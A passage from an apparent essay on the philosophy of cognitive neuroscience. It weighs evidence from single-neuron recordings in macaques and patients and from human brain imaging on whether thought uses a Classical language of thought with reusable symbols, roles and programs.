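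Samuel Gershman suggests a more ambitious division of labour in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2023). He distinguishes the brain's model of how hidden causes produce what it senses from its estimates of which causes are present now. For example, a rat may have learned that a certain danger produces a tone and, a second later, a shock. When it hears the tone, it has to estimate quickly whether that danger is present. Gershman proposes that molecules inside neurons store the parameters of the model, while synapses store what the brain needs to make the estimates.

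If a drug disrupted only the synapses, the animal would seem to have forgotten, but its model would survive and could help it relearn. This is roughly what happened in *Aplysia*. But the parameters could be graded quantities, and the proposal does not require sentences, addresses or a processor that fetches one symbol at a time. The philosophers David Colaço and Jonathan Najenson have questioned whether molecular and synaptic models of memory are rivals. The intermediate position explains the evidence at least as well as Gallistel's and requires fewer undiscovered mechanisms.

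### Working memory and its gates

Reasoning also needs storage that works much faster than any of this. To infer that Ann is kind, a thinker has to bind Ann to *x* within a fraction of a second and then undo the binding. Working memory, the system that holds a few items in mind for seconds at a time, is the most likely place in the brain to find storage that can be written this quickly.

Neuroscientists have two main explanations of how the brain holds an item in working memory. The neurons that represent the item may keep firing, perhaps because they have settled into an attractor. Alternatively, as Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed in 2008, a burst of firing may leave extra calcium at the neurons' synapses, which makes those synapses more effective for about a second. The neurons can then fall silent, and a general signal to the whole network will reactivate the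 item. Under both explanations, the item stays in the circuit that represented it, so neither mechanism provides a separate memory.

The best case for addressing comes from research on how the brain controls what enters working memory. In a model by Michael Frank, Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contains many groups of neurons that can each hold an item. The basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, act as gates. They normally inhibit the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex. When they release this inhibition for one group, that group takes in the current input; otherwise it keeps what it already holds. Another set of gates determines which group's contents influence the rest of the brain. The model learns when to open each gate from signals of whether an outcome was better or worse than expected.

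Suppose such a system receives the sentence "Ann loves Bob". It opens one gate for *Ann* and another for *Bob*, so the first group holds the lover and the second holds the person loved. If someone asks who the lover is, it opens the output gate of the first group. The same steps would work for any two names. In 2013, Trenton Kriete, David Noelle, Jonathan Cohen and O'Reilly added the ability for one group to hold the location of another, much as a computer can store an address inside a record. This helped their model handle combinations of words and roles that it had not encountered in training.

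This is addressing in the sense that the system selects a location independently of what it holds and can replace its contents. It is much more limited than addressing in a computer. The wiring fixes the number of locations, and people can hold only about four items at once. The model also has to learn which gate to open for each purpose, whereas a computer can calculate a new address by adding 1 to an old one. The contents last only seconds, so a jay could not use this system to remember its caches.

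There is better evidence that working memory has gates than that each location has its own gate. Bernhard Baier and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with damage to the prefrontal cortex or the basal ganglia had trouble keeping irrelevant items out of working memory. A single gate for the whole system could explain this result, but it could not send Ann to one location and Bob to another.

If the gates are specific enough, the brain has a small version of the control that moderate Classical LOT requires. The gated items could still be graded patterns, which would make the system Nonclassical. Other circuits would also have to treat *Ann* as the same item in either group. To find out whether they do, researchers need to record directly from neurons while an animal holds several items in order.

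## Recordings from single neurons

Neuroscientists have begun to use recordings from single neurons to look for patterns of activity that represent the same item in different positions, and for signs that the brain treats those patterns as parts of something larger. They record mostly from macaques, and occasionally from people who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

### Remembering places in order

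In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained two macaques to remember short sequences. Two or three dots lit up one after another, each at one of six places on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys looked at the same places in the same order. Across many sessions, the researchers used a microscope and a fluorescent protein to record 5,325 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during the delay.

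The recordings fit a scheme in which the monkeys' brains built every sequence of three dots from 18 parts, one for each of the six places in first, second or third position. The brains could instead have had a separate pattern for each of the 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, like the network with one unit for every thought.

We can treat the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A subspace is a flat slice through that space, such as a plane. Each of the three positions in the sequence had its own plane in the monkeys' neural activity. The planes were almost at right angles, so changing the first place on the screen hardly affected the record of the second. Within each plane, the points for the six places formed a ring, as the places did on the screen.

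Suppose there are only four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 hold the first item, and neurons 3 and 4 hold the second. The place on the right of the ring is (1, 0) and the place on the left is (−1, 0), where a negative number means firing below average. The rings in the recordings shrank with each position, so the second item's numbers are 0.8 times as large as the first's. *Right, then left* is then (1, 0, −0.8, 0), and *left, then right* is (−1, 0, 0.8, 0). In the recordings, however, each plane drew on about a third of the neurons, and many neurons contributed to more than one plane. This is possible because two patterns can use the same neurons in different proportions.

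Xie and colleagues summarise the scheme in an equation:

activity = λ₁Q₁x₁ + λ₂Q₂x₂ + λ₃Q₃x₃

Here x₁ is the first place's position on the ring, Q₁ converts it into a pattern across the neurons, and λ₁ sets the strength of that pattern. The other terms do the same for the second and third places. With the same ring for all three places, the equation reproduced one monkey's data with similarity scores between 0.95 and 0.99. The other monkey's data showed the same arrangement for two dots and, less clearly, for three.

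Xie and colleagues point out that this is a sum of role-filler products like Smolensky's, with the position as the role and the place as the filler. It also comes close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition that the same physical relation should join the parts of an expression, whatever the parts are. But each place has a different pattern in each role. When the researchers trained a decoder (a program that reads the remembered place from the neurons' activity) on one position, it worked poorly on the others. To detect that the first place in one sequence is the second place in another, a later circuit would have to convert one pattern into the other. Single neurons were even less like symbols for places. One responded most to place 6 when it came first, to places 4 and 5 when they came second, and to places 3 and 4 when they came third.

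The decoder could decode sequences that the researchers had left out of its training, and a decoder trained on two-dot sequences also worked on three-dot ones. The researchers withheld these sequences only from the decoder, so the results do not show that the monkeys could handle new sequences. McCoy's test of language models had the same limitation. Xie and colleagues say that future work should test other kinds of item, such as letters, and sequences on which the monkeys have not been trained.

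The monkeys' mistakes suggest that the code is graded. When they chose the wrong place, it was usually near the right one, and when they got the order wrong, they usually swapped neighbouring items. The planes for neighbouring positions in the sequence also overlapped more than those for the first and third, and Xie and colleagues propose that this overlap causes the swaps. If so, small departures from clean separation affect what the monkeys do. However, places on a ring themselves differ by degree, so a memory for names might be closer to digital.

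A language of thought also needs operations that work on its parts. In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Zhenghe Tian, Jingwen Chen and colleagues had macaques memorise a sequence and then recall it forwards or backwards, depending on a cue. When the cue called for a new order, the items moved between the subspaces for the different positions, and two extra subspaces appeared temporarily. Programmers swapping the values of two variables often use a temporary variable for a similar reason, since copying the first value over the second would erase the second. The cue specified only the order, so the monkeys needed a procedure that worked for whatever locations they were remembering. This may be the closest recordings have come to an operation that depends on an item's position in a structure and not on what the item is.

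Researchers know less about what directs each item to its subspace. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, found a possible answer in the theta rhythm, a slow wave of activity that repeats several times a second. The relation between the neurons' spikes and the phase of this wave was specific to each position's subspace, and it broke down when the monkeys made mistakes. The rhythm may help control the gates of working memory, but whatever caused the mistakes could also have disrupted this relation.

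### A private alphabet of strokes

The researchers chose the items in these experiments, but Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, let two macaques develop their own. They then searched for them in the brain by looking for activity with three properties. *Invariance* means the activity doesn't change with details that don't matter to the task. *Categorical structure* means each symbol has its own pattern, and activity stays close to one of these patterns even when the stimulus varies smoothly. *Recombination* means a symbol's pattern returns whenever the symbol combines with others.

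The monkeys traced figures on a touchscreen with a finger. Their reward depended mainly on how closely the finished drawing matched the figure, so they could start anywhere and go in either direction. With practice, each monkey settled on a particular stroke for each simple shape, such as a circle or an L, but the two monkeys used different strokes for the same shapes. So if a monkey drew an unfamiliar figure with its own habitual strokes, the figure alone could not explain its choice of strokes.

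On each trial, the figure appeared while the monkey kept its finger on a button, and after a delay of up to about two seconds a tone signaled that it could start drawing. The delay let the researchers record neural activity while the monkey planned a stroke with its hand still. They had implanted electrodes in eight areas of the frontal cortex: the primary motor cortex, which drives movement, four areas that help plan and order movements, and three prefrontal areas associated with more abstract thinking. On average they recorded about 48 units per area in each monkey, where a unit is either one neuron or a few neurons whose signals could not be separated.

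To test invariance, the researchers moved the shapes by up to 9.6 centimetres and made some up to 2.5 times as large as others. Earlier studies had found that changes this large alter the activity of the arm muscles and the primary motor cortex. A monkey that had memorised one movement for each picture should have failed, and one trying to save effort should have started each shape at the nearest point. Both monkeys kept to their usual strokes. In the ventral premotor cortex, a planning area towards the side of the brain, activity before the tone depended on the stroke and hardly at all on the shape's location or size. A decoder trained to identify strokes at one location could also identify them at others. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, activity depended on the location but very little on the stroke.

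For categorical structure, the researchers made series of figures that changed gradually from one familiar shape into another, for example from a U into a circle. They scored each drawing by its average distance from the monkey's usual strokes for the two shapes:

score = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

A drawing at a distance of 1 from the U strokes and 4 from the circle strokes scores 0.2. Along the series, the scores stayed low, jumped at some point and then stayed high. They would have risen steadily if the monkey had just traced what it saw. For the figure at the boundary, a monkey sometimes drew its U and sometimes its circle.

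The researchers then applied the same formula to the distances between patterns of neural activity, and the ventral premotor cortex showed the same jump. When a monkey saw the boundary figure, activity there moved towards one of two states, depending on which stroke the monkey was about to make. The two states took longer to separate than for clear figures, and the monkeys took longer to react. Tian and colleagues suggest that the two patterns compete until one dominates.

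To test recombination, the researchers gave the monkeys complex figures made by joining several simple shapes. Each figure could be divided into strokes in many ways. When the monkeys drew figures they had never seen, over 74% of their strokes matched their own repertoire, while under 21% matched the other monkey's. To check whether the monkeys were reusing only pieces of strokes, the researchers also simulated repertoires that joined the halves of each monkey's strokes differently. Under 43% of the monkeys' strokes matched these. While the monkeys practised complex figures, their reward had depended partly on using strokes that fitted the component shapes, which gave them some encouragement to divide figures up. The researchers removed this incentive for the new figures, and it had never favoured a particular starting point or direction.

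Just before a monkey drew a circle as part of a complex figure, activity in its ventral premotor cortex was similar to the activity before it drew only a circle. In the presupplementary motor area, which helps to order actions, activity differed between the two situations.

### Why one area stood out

Each of the three properties was strongest in the ventral premotor cortex. Two further tests made simpler explanations less likely. When several shapes were on the screen, activity in this area reflected the stroke the monkey was planning, not the shape it was looking at. The researchers also tried to predict neural activity from the finger's velocity, using one rule for all the strokes. This worked in the primary motor cortex but not in the ventral premotor cortex, so activity there doesn't just track the finger's movement.

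Many neuroscientists would have expected to find symbols in the prefrontal cortex, where earlier studies had found neurons that represent rules and categories. In *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems* (Schenkman, 2026), Charlie Wilson, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, said it was striking how specific the activity seemed to be to one area. Tian and colleagues point out that monkeys in most earlier studies made simple movements to report a decision, whereas in this study success depended on the details of a skilled movement. The area's connections also suit the task. It exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex and the presupplementary motor area, receives information about shape and space, and sends signals directly to the primary motor cortex and the spinal cord.

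The evidence that other areas lack such symbols is weaker. The researchers sampled only about 48 units in each area, from small patches of cortex, so they could have missed a group of neurons nearby. The result also doesn't show that symbols for other purposes are in the same place. Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) recorded from the premotor cortex of two people with speech neuroprostheses, devices that turn brain activity into speech. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, they conclude that this region also plans words by combining reusable parts.

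### How the strokes differ from words

In Rockefeller University's *The neural basis of thought symbols identified for the first time*, Winrich Freiwald, the senior researcher, compares the ventral premotor cortex to "a sort of mental typewriter". The comparison is good, but it suggests a limit. A typewriter has a separate key for each letter, but the typist composes the sentence, so the ventral premotor cortex may likewise supply symbols that are combined elsewhere in the brain.

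The strokes resemble Classical symbols in some respects. Each has a distinct pattern of activity, and these patterns could not be predicted from velocity, which suggests that they are closer to arbitrary labels than to descriptions of the movement. Competition between the patterns could also give them some of the stability of attractors. But none of the three criteria requires later processes to ignore variation within a category. The pattern for a circle is not a digit if small differences in the activity before the stroke affect its shape or speed.

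The timing of the analysis raises another difficulty. Tian and colleagues compared complex figures with single shapes in the half-second before a stroke began, and found that the circle pattern returns when the monkey is about to draw a circle. But a Classical constituent has to be present whenever the whole expression is, so the more important moment is after the monkey has planned an entire figure but before it starts drawing. If the monkey chooses each stroke only after finishing the last, there may be no representation of the whole. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on unpublished papers, noted that one monkey consistently used two strokes to draw a circle inside a complex figure, and asked for closer analysis of such patterns to support the claim that monkeys recombine strokes into sequences.

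Tian and colleagues are also careful about how far the word "symbol" goes. They say that animals' symbols may lack three properties found in human language, mathematics and abstract reasoning:

- Reversible reference is the ability to go from a sign to the thing it represents and back again. Someone who learns that a certain mark means *banana* can also pick out the mark when shown a banana.
- Higher-order relations are relations between relations, as in "Ann is to Bob as Carol is to Dan".
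- Recursive syntax allows a structure to contain another of the same kind, as in "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that it is raining".

A Classical theory of human thought needs at least the last of these, because connectives such as *and* and *or* must be able to join sentences that already contain connectives. A long sequence of strokes need not contain any such structure.

### Repeat A, then B, then C

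The same group has looked for the rules that put strokes in order. Tian, Hanuska and colleagues taught macaques to draw figures according to a pattern they write as AⁿBᵐCᵏ (*Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex*, preprint, January 2026). The monkeys had to draw every example of one shape, then all of a second, then all of a third. If the order was circle, dash, chevron, a figure with two circles, one dash and three chevrons had to be drawn circle, circle, dash, chevron, chevron, chevron. The monkeys were given no cue for which stroke came next. They succeeded on the first attempt with new figures, including harder ones.

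While the monkeys drew, activity in the frontal cortex reflected whether the current shape was the first, second or third kind, regardless of which shape filled that role. It also reflected how far the monkey had got in repeating the shape. These signals were strongest in the presupplementary motor area, where activity had also differed between single shapes and complex figures.

Together, the two experiments suggest that the ventral premotor cortex represents a stroke in much the same way whatever it belongs to, while the presupplementary motor area represents a role regardless of which stroke fills it. If the two areas work together, as their connections would allow, the monkey has role-filler independence that is physically visible as a separation between brain areas. The recordings do not show how roles are bound to strokes, so that "first kind of shape" produces the pattern for a circle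 on one trial and the pattern for a dash on another.

Tian, Hanuska and colleagues suggest that the presupplementary motor area may run something like a *for* loop, the part of a computer program that repeats an instruction a set number of times. The area would keep track of how many repetitions remain and move to the next shape when none are left. Freiwald told Schenkman that researchers were beginning to see "loops and clauses, and elementary symbols" in different parts of the brain.

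The loop is only a suggestion, and a simpler process might be enough. In the experiment with complex figures, the image stayed on the screen while the monkey drew, and its finger left a visible line. If the same was true here, a monkey could look for another circle and switch to dashes when it found none, without keeping count. The activity that tracks repetitions is some evidence against this, although it could also reflect the passage of time or progress towards the reward. The grammar is also simple. A finite-state machine with one state for each kind of shape could follow it, because no phrase has to fit inside another.

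Even a real loop would not have to use digits. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A neural circuit algorithm for action grammar*, trained an artificial network to produce sequences with two kinds of shape, such as three As followed by two Bs. Before starting a sequence, the network moves to a state that encodes the number of As and the number of Bs along perpendicular directions. Each A then moves the state along a path for A. After the last A, the state crosses to the path for B, preserving the number of Bs.

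The network tracks repetitions by its distance from a stopping point, much as a person walking to the corner passes more houses by starting five houses away than three, without writing down a number. It produces longer sequences than any it was trained on by starting further along the same direction. Because the distance grows with the number of repetitions, the code is analog in Maley's sense. Liu and colleagues describe the network as a neural implementation of a symbolic algorithm, and it does follow a rule, but it does so with a graded quantity, as a Nonclassical theory would predict. They offer these features as predictions for future recordings from monkeys.

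Strong Classical LOT also requires the instructions for the loop to be stored in memory. Months of training could instead have built this one routine into the monkeys' neural connections. Activity during the routine looks similar in either case.

### Finding out who "he" is

Drawing differs greatly from thinking that Ann loves Bob. The best evidence about thoughts of people comes from patients with epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, respond to a particular person or thing. These neurons are called *concept cells*. A concept cell for a person fires when the patient sees a picture of that person, reads or hears their name, or just remembers them.

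In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024) studied how concept cells respond when a sentence refers to someone with a pronoun instead of a name. According to Dolan's *Concept cells and pronouns* (2024), the study included 22 patients. The researchers first showed them pictures of familiar people and characters to find cells that responded more strongly to some than to others. The patients then read pairs of sentences such as "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant. He ordered a drink", and answered a question about who had done what.

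Dijksterhuis and colleagues analysed 307 units in the hippocampus. A cell selective for Shrek fired when the patient read "Shrek", and fired again at "he" if the pronoun referred to him. The cases they distinguished included sentences that mentioned Shrek but used the pronoun for someone else. When the cell responded strongly to the pronoun, the patient was more likely to answer the question correctly.

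A pronoun works somewhat like the variable *x* in "if x loves Bob then x is kind". The word "he" could refer to almost any male, so the brain must have connected it to Shrek for the duration of the passage. The recordings show the result of that connection but not the mechanism that made it, and the sentences were simple enough for the patients to find the right person by gender alone. The recordings also do not show that the brain distinguishes Shrek as the one who acts from Shrek as the one acted on. A cell that fires the same way for "Shrek saw Fiona" and "Fiona saw Shrek" would encode the filler, Shrek, but not his role.

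The ambiguous sentences were the most informative for the Classical theory. In an example that Dolan reports, Donald Trump and Shrek walk into a bar, and "he" sits at the table. Patients had to say whom they had imagined sitting down. They were more likely to choose Shrek on trials when the Shrek cell had fired more strongly at his name, before the pronoun appeared. If the strength of that response helps to cause the choice, the brain has a category for Shrek but, at least in these cells, no symbol for him that works like a digit, whose effect doesn't depend on how strongly it is written. A defender of the theory could reply that the firing rate reflects how much attention the patient paid to Shrek, and that some other population of cells holds the symbol itself. This is possible, but it would mean that concept cells are not the symbols the theory requires.

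Concept cells also respond to associated concepts. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a 2026 review, describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* It also reports that pairing two pictures can lead a cell that responded to only one of them to respond to both within hours. In this respect a concept cell is unlike a word, since *bread* does not come to mean butter by often appearing next to *butter*. Groups of cells could still represent two associated concepts separately, as long as the groups don't overlap too much.

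Comparing people or things can also reactivate concept cells. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021), patients compared pictures. About half of the concept cells fired again in response to a non-preferred picture if the task required comparing it with the cell's preferred picture. The cells could fall silent in between and still respond when the concept became relevant again, which fits the proposal that synapses briefly hold items in working memory without continuous firing. The renewed firing indicates that a concept is part of a comparison. But to represent that Ann is taller than Bob, the brain must also record who is taller, and renewed firing alone doesn't carry that information.

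### Symbols in the brain's maps

In 2023, Nina Kazanina and David Poeppel argued that neuroscientists had already found the ingredients of a language of thought in the cells that animals use to navigate, which are in the hippocampus and nearby areas. They were responding to critics who had long called a neural language of thought implausible. The best known of these cells are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular place.

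Object-vector cells, which Øyvind Høydal and colleagues reported in mice in 2019, fit the argument better. One such cell might fire whenever the mouse is 20 centimetres north of an object, whatever the object is. It represents a relation without specifying the object, rather like *north of x*. But if there are two objects in the box, the cell fires to the north of each. To represent that it is north of the bottle, the mouse needs to bind the cell's activity to some representation of the bottle. The cell's firing also falls off gradually as the mouse moves away from the preferred position, so the relation is graded.

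One of Sander van Bree's 2024 objections to the proposal concerns remapping. When a rat enters a different room, many of its place cells fall silent and others become active. A cell active in both rooms may fire near the door in one and in the far corner of the other, and two cells that fire at neighbouring places in the first room may fire at distant places in the second. A place cell therefore has no fixed meaning of its own. But Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a constituent must contribute roughly the same meaning to every expression it occurs in, since otherwise someone who understood "Ann loves Bob" might not understand "Bob loves Ann".

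One possible reply is that remapping is orderly, because the old map usually returns when the rat goes back to the first room. A computer also reuses memory locations for different purposes, without confusion as long as the program keeps track of them. But the rest of the brain would then need information about which map was in use to interpret any cell, so the symbol would be the state of a whole population and not the firing of one neuron. The objection also applies much less to object-vector cells, which seem to keep their preferred distances and their directions relative to one another when the mouse changes rooms. Remapping is therefore a good reason to doubt that place cells are words, but a weaker reason to doubt the rest of Kazanina and Poeppel's case.

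Human concept cells seem to have more stable meanings. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports recordings from 1,415 neurons in patients who learned a story about concepts for which they already had responsive cells. During deep sleep after the story, the cells for these concepts became active again, often together, but not in the order of the story's events. In rodents, by contrast, place cells can fire during rest in an order that matches a route. Sleep may be the wrong time to look for the structure of a thought, and the order of the story may have been stored elsewhere. The prefrontal subspaces that Xie and colleagues found do preserve order, but their monkeys were remembering dots, and nobody has yet recorded the same arrangement for the people mentioned in a sentence.

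## Brain imaging in people

Recording from single neurons in a person requires surgery, so researchers can rarely do it. Most evidence about how human brains handle sentences, logic and instructions comes from scanners outside the head. Researchers can use them to study people solving problems that monkeys could not attempt, but each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons.

### What scanners can and cannot detect

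Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons draw in extra blood over several seconds, so the signal shows where activity changed but only roughly when. In one study of sentences, each small region the researchers mapped held about a million neurons, according to Yale Scientific.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks, millisecond by millisecond, the magnetic fields that electrical currents in neurons produce. In *Language at a glance*, 36 people saw three words at once. Within about 125 milliseconds, their temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, was responding more strongly to sentences than to unstructured lists. But MEG can detect these fields only when many thousands of neurons act together, and researchers have to estimate where in the brain the fields come from.

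Neither method can show whether a code is digital. Suppose a region contains a million neurons, each either on or off, and the signal depends on how many are on. The signal can then take a million and one values, so a digital code would look graded. Two strings with the same number of 1s, such as 1100 and 0011, would look identical. A graded code can also look discrete, because a decoder whose only outputs are "Ann" and "Bob" will produce one or the other however gradually the activity shifts between them. Imaging can still show which distinctions the brain makes, where and in what order, which is enough to test some claims about structure.

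### Who did what to whom

Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene (2015) used fMRI to look for differences in brain activity between sentences like "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck". A region that responded only to the words would respond to both sentences in the same way. A decoder could distinguish the sentences using activity in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, a strip along the upper temporal lobe. The researchers varied the wording separately from the meaning, so the decoder could not rely on which noun came first. Activity in this region also predicted how strongly the amygdala responded to sentences whose emotional force depended on who did what to whom, such as one in which a grandfather kicks a baby and one in which the baby kicks him.

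In a second experiment, Frankland and Greene found two neighbouring patches within the region. Activity in one carried information about who performed the action, and activity in the other about who or what the action was done to. They compared the patches to a computer's data registers, which are small stores with fixed roles and changing contents.

This is good evidence that the human brain separates roles from their fillers, much as the monkeys' brains did with remembered places. For the two patches to work like a computer's registers, the brain would also have to be able to copy an item from one to the other without changing its meaning. Frankland and Greene did not show that the brain can move *truck* from one patch to the other, or that later circuits treat the two patterns as the same item.

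Groups of neurons could also produce the result without anything like a digital register. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* describes a simulated network in which each word has an assembly of neurons in a "content" area, and that assembly activates another in an area for the word's current role. A decoder should then be able to read a word's role from the role areas but not from the content area, which fits what Frankland and Greene found.

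### Which operation combines two words

Finding a brain region that responds to word combinations does not explain how it combines the words. *Compositionality in the semantic network* (Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) compared three possible operations for combining words, using fMRI data from 85 people in four earlier studies. The participants had read two-word phrases such as "ski jacket" while doing various tasks.

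Each operation starts from vectors that represent words by the words that appear near them in large collections of text. The first adds the two vectors. The second multiplies them number by number, so a feature is strong in the phrase only if it is strong in both words. The third transforms each word's vector according to the word's role before adding them, which distinguishes a dog house, a kind of house, from a house dog, a kind of dog. For example, let *dog* be (1, 2) and *house* be (3, 1), and let the third operation halve the vector of the phrase's first word. The real version learns a more complicated transformation for each role.

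| Operation | *Dog house* | *House dog* |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Multiplication | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Role-specific | (3.5, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |

For each pair of phrases, Ciapparelli and colleagues calculated how much the vectors produced by each operation differed, and how much the brain activity differed. An operation fits a region if the pairs whose vectors differ most also tend to differ most in that region's activity.

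The researchers had expected the role-specific operation to fit activity in the angular gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain that earlier studies had linked to relations between concepts. Activity in the left angular gyrus reflected the meanings of words but not their combination. The clearest evidence of combination came from part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, where multiplication described the combination best. This was true even when participants only had to notice whether a word had appeared in the previous phrase, so the brain seems to combine words automatically.

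Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so it suits "red boat", which describes something that is both red and a boat, better than "dog house". It could not distinguish *Ann loves Bob* from *Bob loves Ann*. If this frontal region contributes to sentence-like thought, some other process must track who does what to whom, perhaps in the patches that Frankland and Greene found. The comparison also could not have supported a digital code, because all three operations use graded vectors, and it covered only two-word phrases. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* describes research on how the brain composes the meaning of whole sentences as having "only just started".

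### Several inner languages

Stanislas Dehaene's group looks for structure in nonverbal patterns. In *Mental compression of spatial sequences in human working memory using numerical and geometrical primitives*, Al Roumi, Marti and colleagues (2021) used MEG to record people watching a dot move among the corners of an octagon. Some sequences followed a simple rule and others did not. With the corners numbered 0 to 7, the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 can be described by the instruction "move one step clockwise" and a number of repetitions. The sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7 traces two squares, so its description is a little longer. An irregular sequence may have no description shorter than a list of its corners.

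The instructions came from a small formal language whose basic operations include steps around the octagon and reflections. *The language of geometry* had already found that adults from different cultures and five-year-old children quickly detected and used these regularities. In the MEG study, people made fewer errors when a sequence had a shorter description. A decoder could often read the next location from their brain activity before the dot appeared there.

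Al Roumi and colleagues also decoded the operations themselves and a signal for each item's number in the sequence. The number signal recurred periodically, in step with the sequence's structure. These results are the most interesting for a language of thought. A clockwise step moves the eye right at the top of the octagon and left at the bottom, so a signal common to all clockwise steps would represent a relation and not just a direction of movement.

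The group then turned to sounds in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (2023). Participants heard sequences of 16 sounds of two kinds during fMRI or MEG. A person might remember a pattern such as *xxYYxYxY* as "two groups of two, then an alternation of four". *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), by Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, had already shown in behavioural experiments that the length of the shortest description in such a language explained people's performance better than six rival models. In the imaging study, brain activity increased with the length of the description. Occasional wrong sounds in the second half of a sequence produced a weaker response when the sequence was more complex, as expected if people were less sure what was coming.

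Dehaene and colleagues concluded in 2022 that humans "possess multiple internal languages of thought, akin to computer languages", for domains such as mathematics, music and shape. Piccinini notes that if the comparison with computer languages is strict, their conclusion amounts to strong Classical LOT. He replies that graded compression could explain the evidence, as it could explain the behavioural results on shapes.

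The imaging results add something to the behavioural evidence, because a signal for an operation is more direct evidence than a pattern of errors. But the increase in activity with complexity is weak evidence about format, since a longer description means more work for almost any system. The signals for operations also don't show that the brain stores a program and then executes it. A circuit could represent "one step clockwise" as a graded pattern and apply it repeatedly without reading any instructions.

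This proposal also differs from Fodor's in positing multiple languages. If music, shape and mathematics each have their own language, a thought that combines these domains needs either a further common language or a means of translation. The studies of sequences test one domain at a time, so they do not show how the brain would combine them.

### Running a program in the head

Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with programs in replay*, gave people something much closer to a computer program. On the first day, participants learned links between an END token and 12 objects, such as a newspaper and a spaceship. On the second day, they learned that each object stood for one of six operations on a cartoon face. The face had a crown or a fedora, hands or feet, and a round or spiky shape. Three operations switched one of these features to its alternative. The other three were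 branches, which used a feature to determine which object came next.

Suppose *newspaper* means "swap the hat" and leads to *spaceship*, which means "go to *piano* if the hat is a fedora and to *key* if it is a crown". A participant who starts with *newspaper* and a face wearing a crown should imagine the crown becoming a fedora, move to *spaceship*, and then move to *piano*. On the third day, participants saw a starting object and a face, and had up to 20 seconds to work through three or four operations in their heads. They then answered questions about the intermediate and final objects and faces.

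The 29 people in the analysis performed above chance. They took longer and made more mistakes on longer programs. Extra branches made them worse at remembering the objects on the path, and extra swaps made them worse at remembering the face, as one would expect if they were carrying out the steps. By the end of the thinking period, programs with similar paths also produced similar brain activity in a network that included prefrontal and parietal areas.

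To see what happened in between, Veselic and colleagues trained decoders on MEG recordings of participants looking at the objects and faces one at a time, then applied them to the recordings of people thinking. They looked for replay, in which the brain rapidly reactivates a sequence of representations, as place cells do when a resting rodent's brain retraces a route. In people working through the programs, signals for linked objects tended to appear about 80 milliseconds apart, but only on trials that they answered correctly. The more accurate half of the group replayed only correct paths, while the rest also replayed incorrect ones.

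The signals for operations are harder to explain as memories of pictures. For example, a decoder was trained to recognise "swap" from the objects for swapping shapes and limbs, then tested on the objects for swapping hats, which were not in its training data. Veselic and colleagues found a regular order of events around each replayed object.

| Delay | What the decoders or later analysis detected |
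|---|---|
| 10–30 ms after the object | The type of operation, swap or branch |
| About 60 ms after the object | The feature it applied to, and the specific operation |
| About 80 ms after the object | A linked object in the program |
| 110–120 ms after an object and its operation | The new value of the feature, for swaps but not branches |
| 180–360 ms after replay began | Greater similarity to activity on trials with similar paths |

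These times are averages over many weak signals. The decoders for the face's features were right between 56% and 64% of the time in the test recordings, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody could follow a single program step by step in one person's recording.

### What it means that people had learned the parts

Participants had spent two days learning the links, the operations and their effects on the face. Only the combinations were new, with an average of 42 different correct paths per person. The experiment therefore shows what brains do with memorised instructions, but it cannot show that people without such training think by running programs.

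Even so, the findings match several parts of the Classical account. The researchers assigned objects to operations at random, so each object was an arbitrary sign for what it meant. The brain had separate signals for "swap" and "hat", which are reusable parts of "swap the hat". What people had stored in memory determined which operation they performed next, which is roughly what strong Classical LOT means by a program controlling a processor.

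However, the results are compatible with Piccinini's suggestion that people follow memorised instructions using graded codes. They also fit his view that language helps to structure thought. The researchers collected data for the decoders while participants judged written labels for the operations, so the signal for "swap" could partly be a signal for the word.

Most of the replay ran backwards, from later objects to earlier ones, which is a more serious problem for equating replay with executing the program. A computer could not execute the example in that order, because the choice at *spaceship* depends on the hat that results from *newspaper*. Veselic and colleagues note that reverse replay in rodents often follows recently taken paths and probably reinforces what the animal has learned. In their own participants, it may have helped to check or remember a path that some other process had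 worked out. The best evidence that replay contributes to the computation is that the new feature appeared just after an object and its operation, but the researchers say their findings do not prove this. Proving it would require disrupting the replay and showing that people then get the wrong answer.

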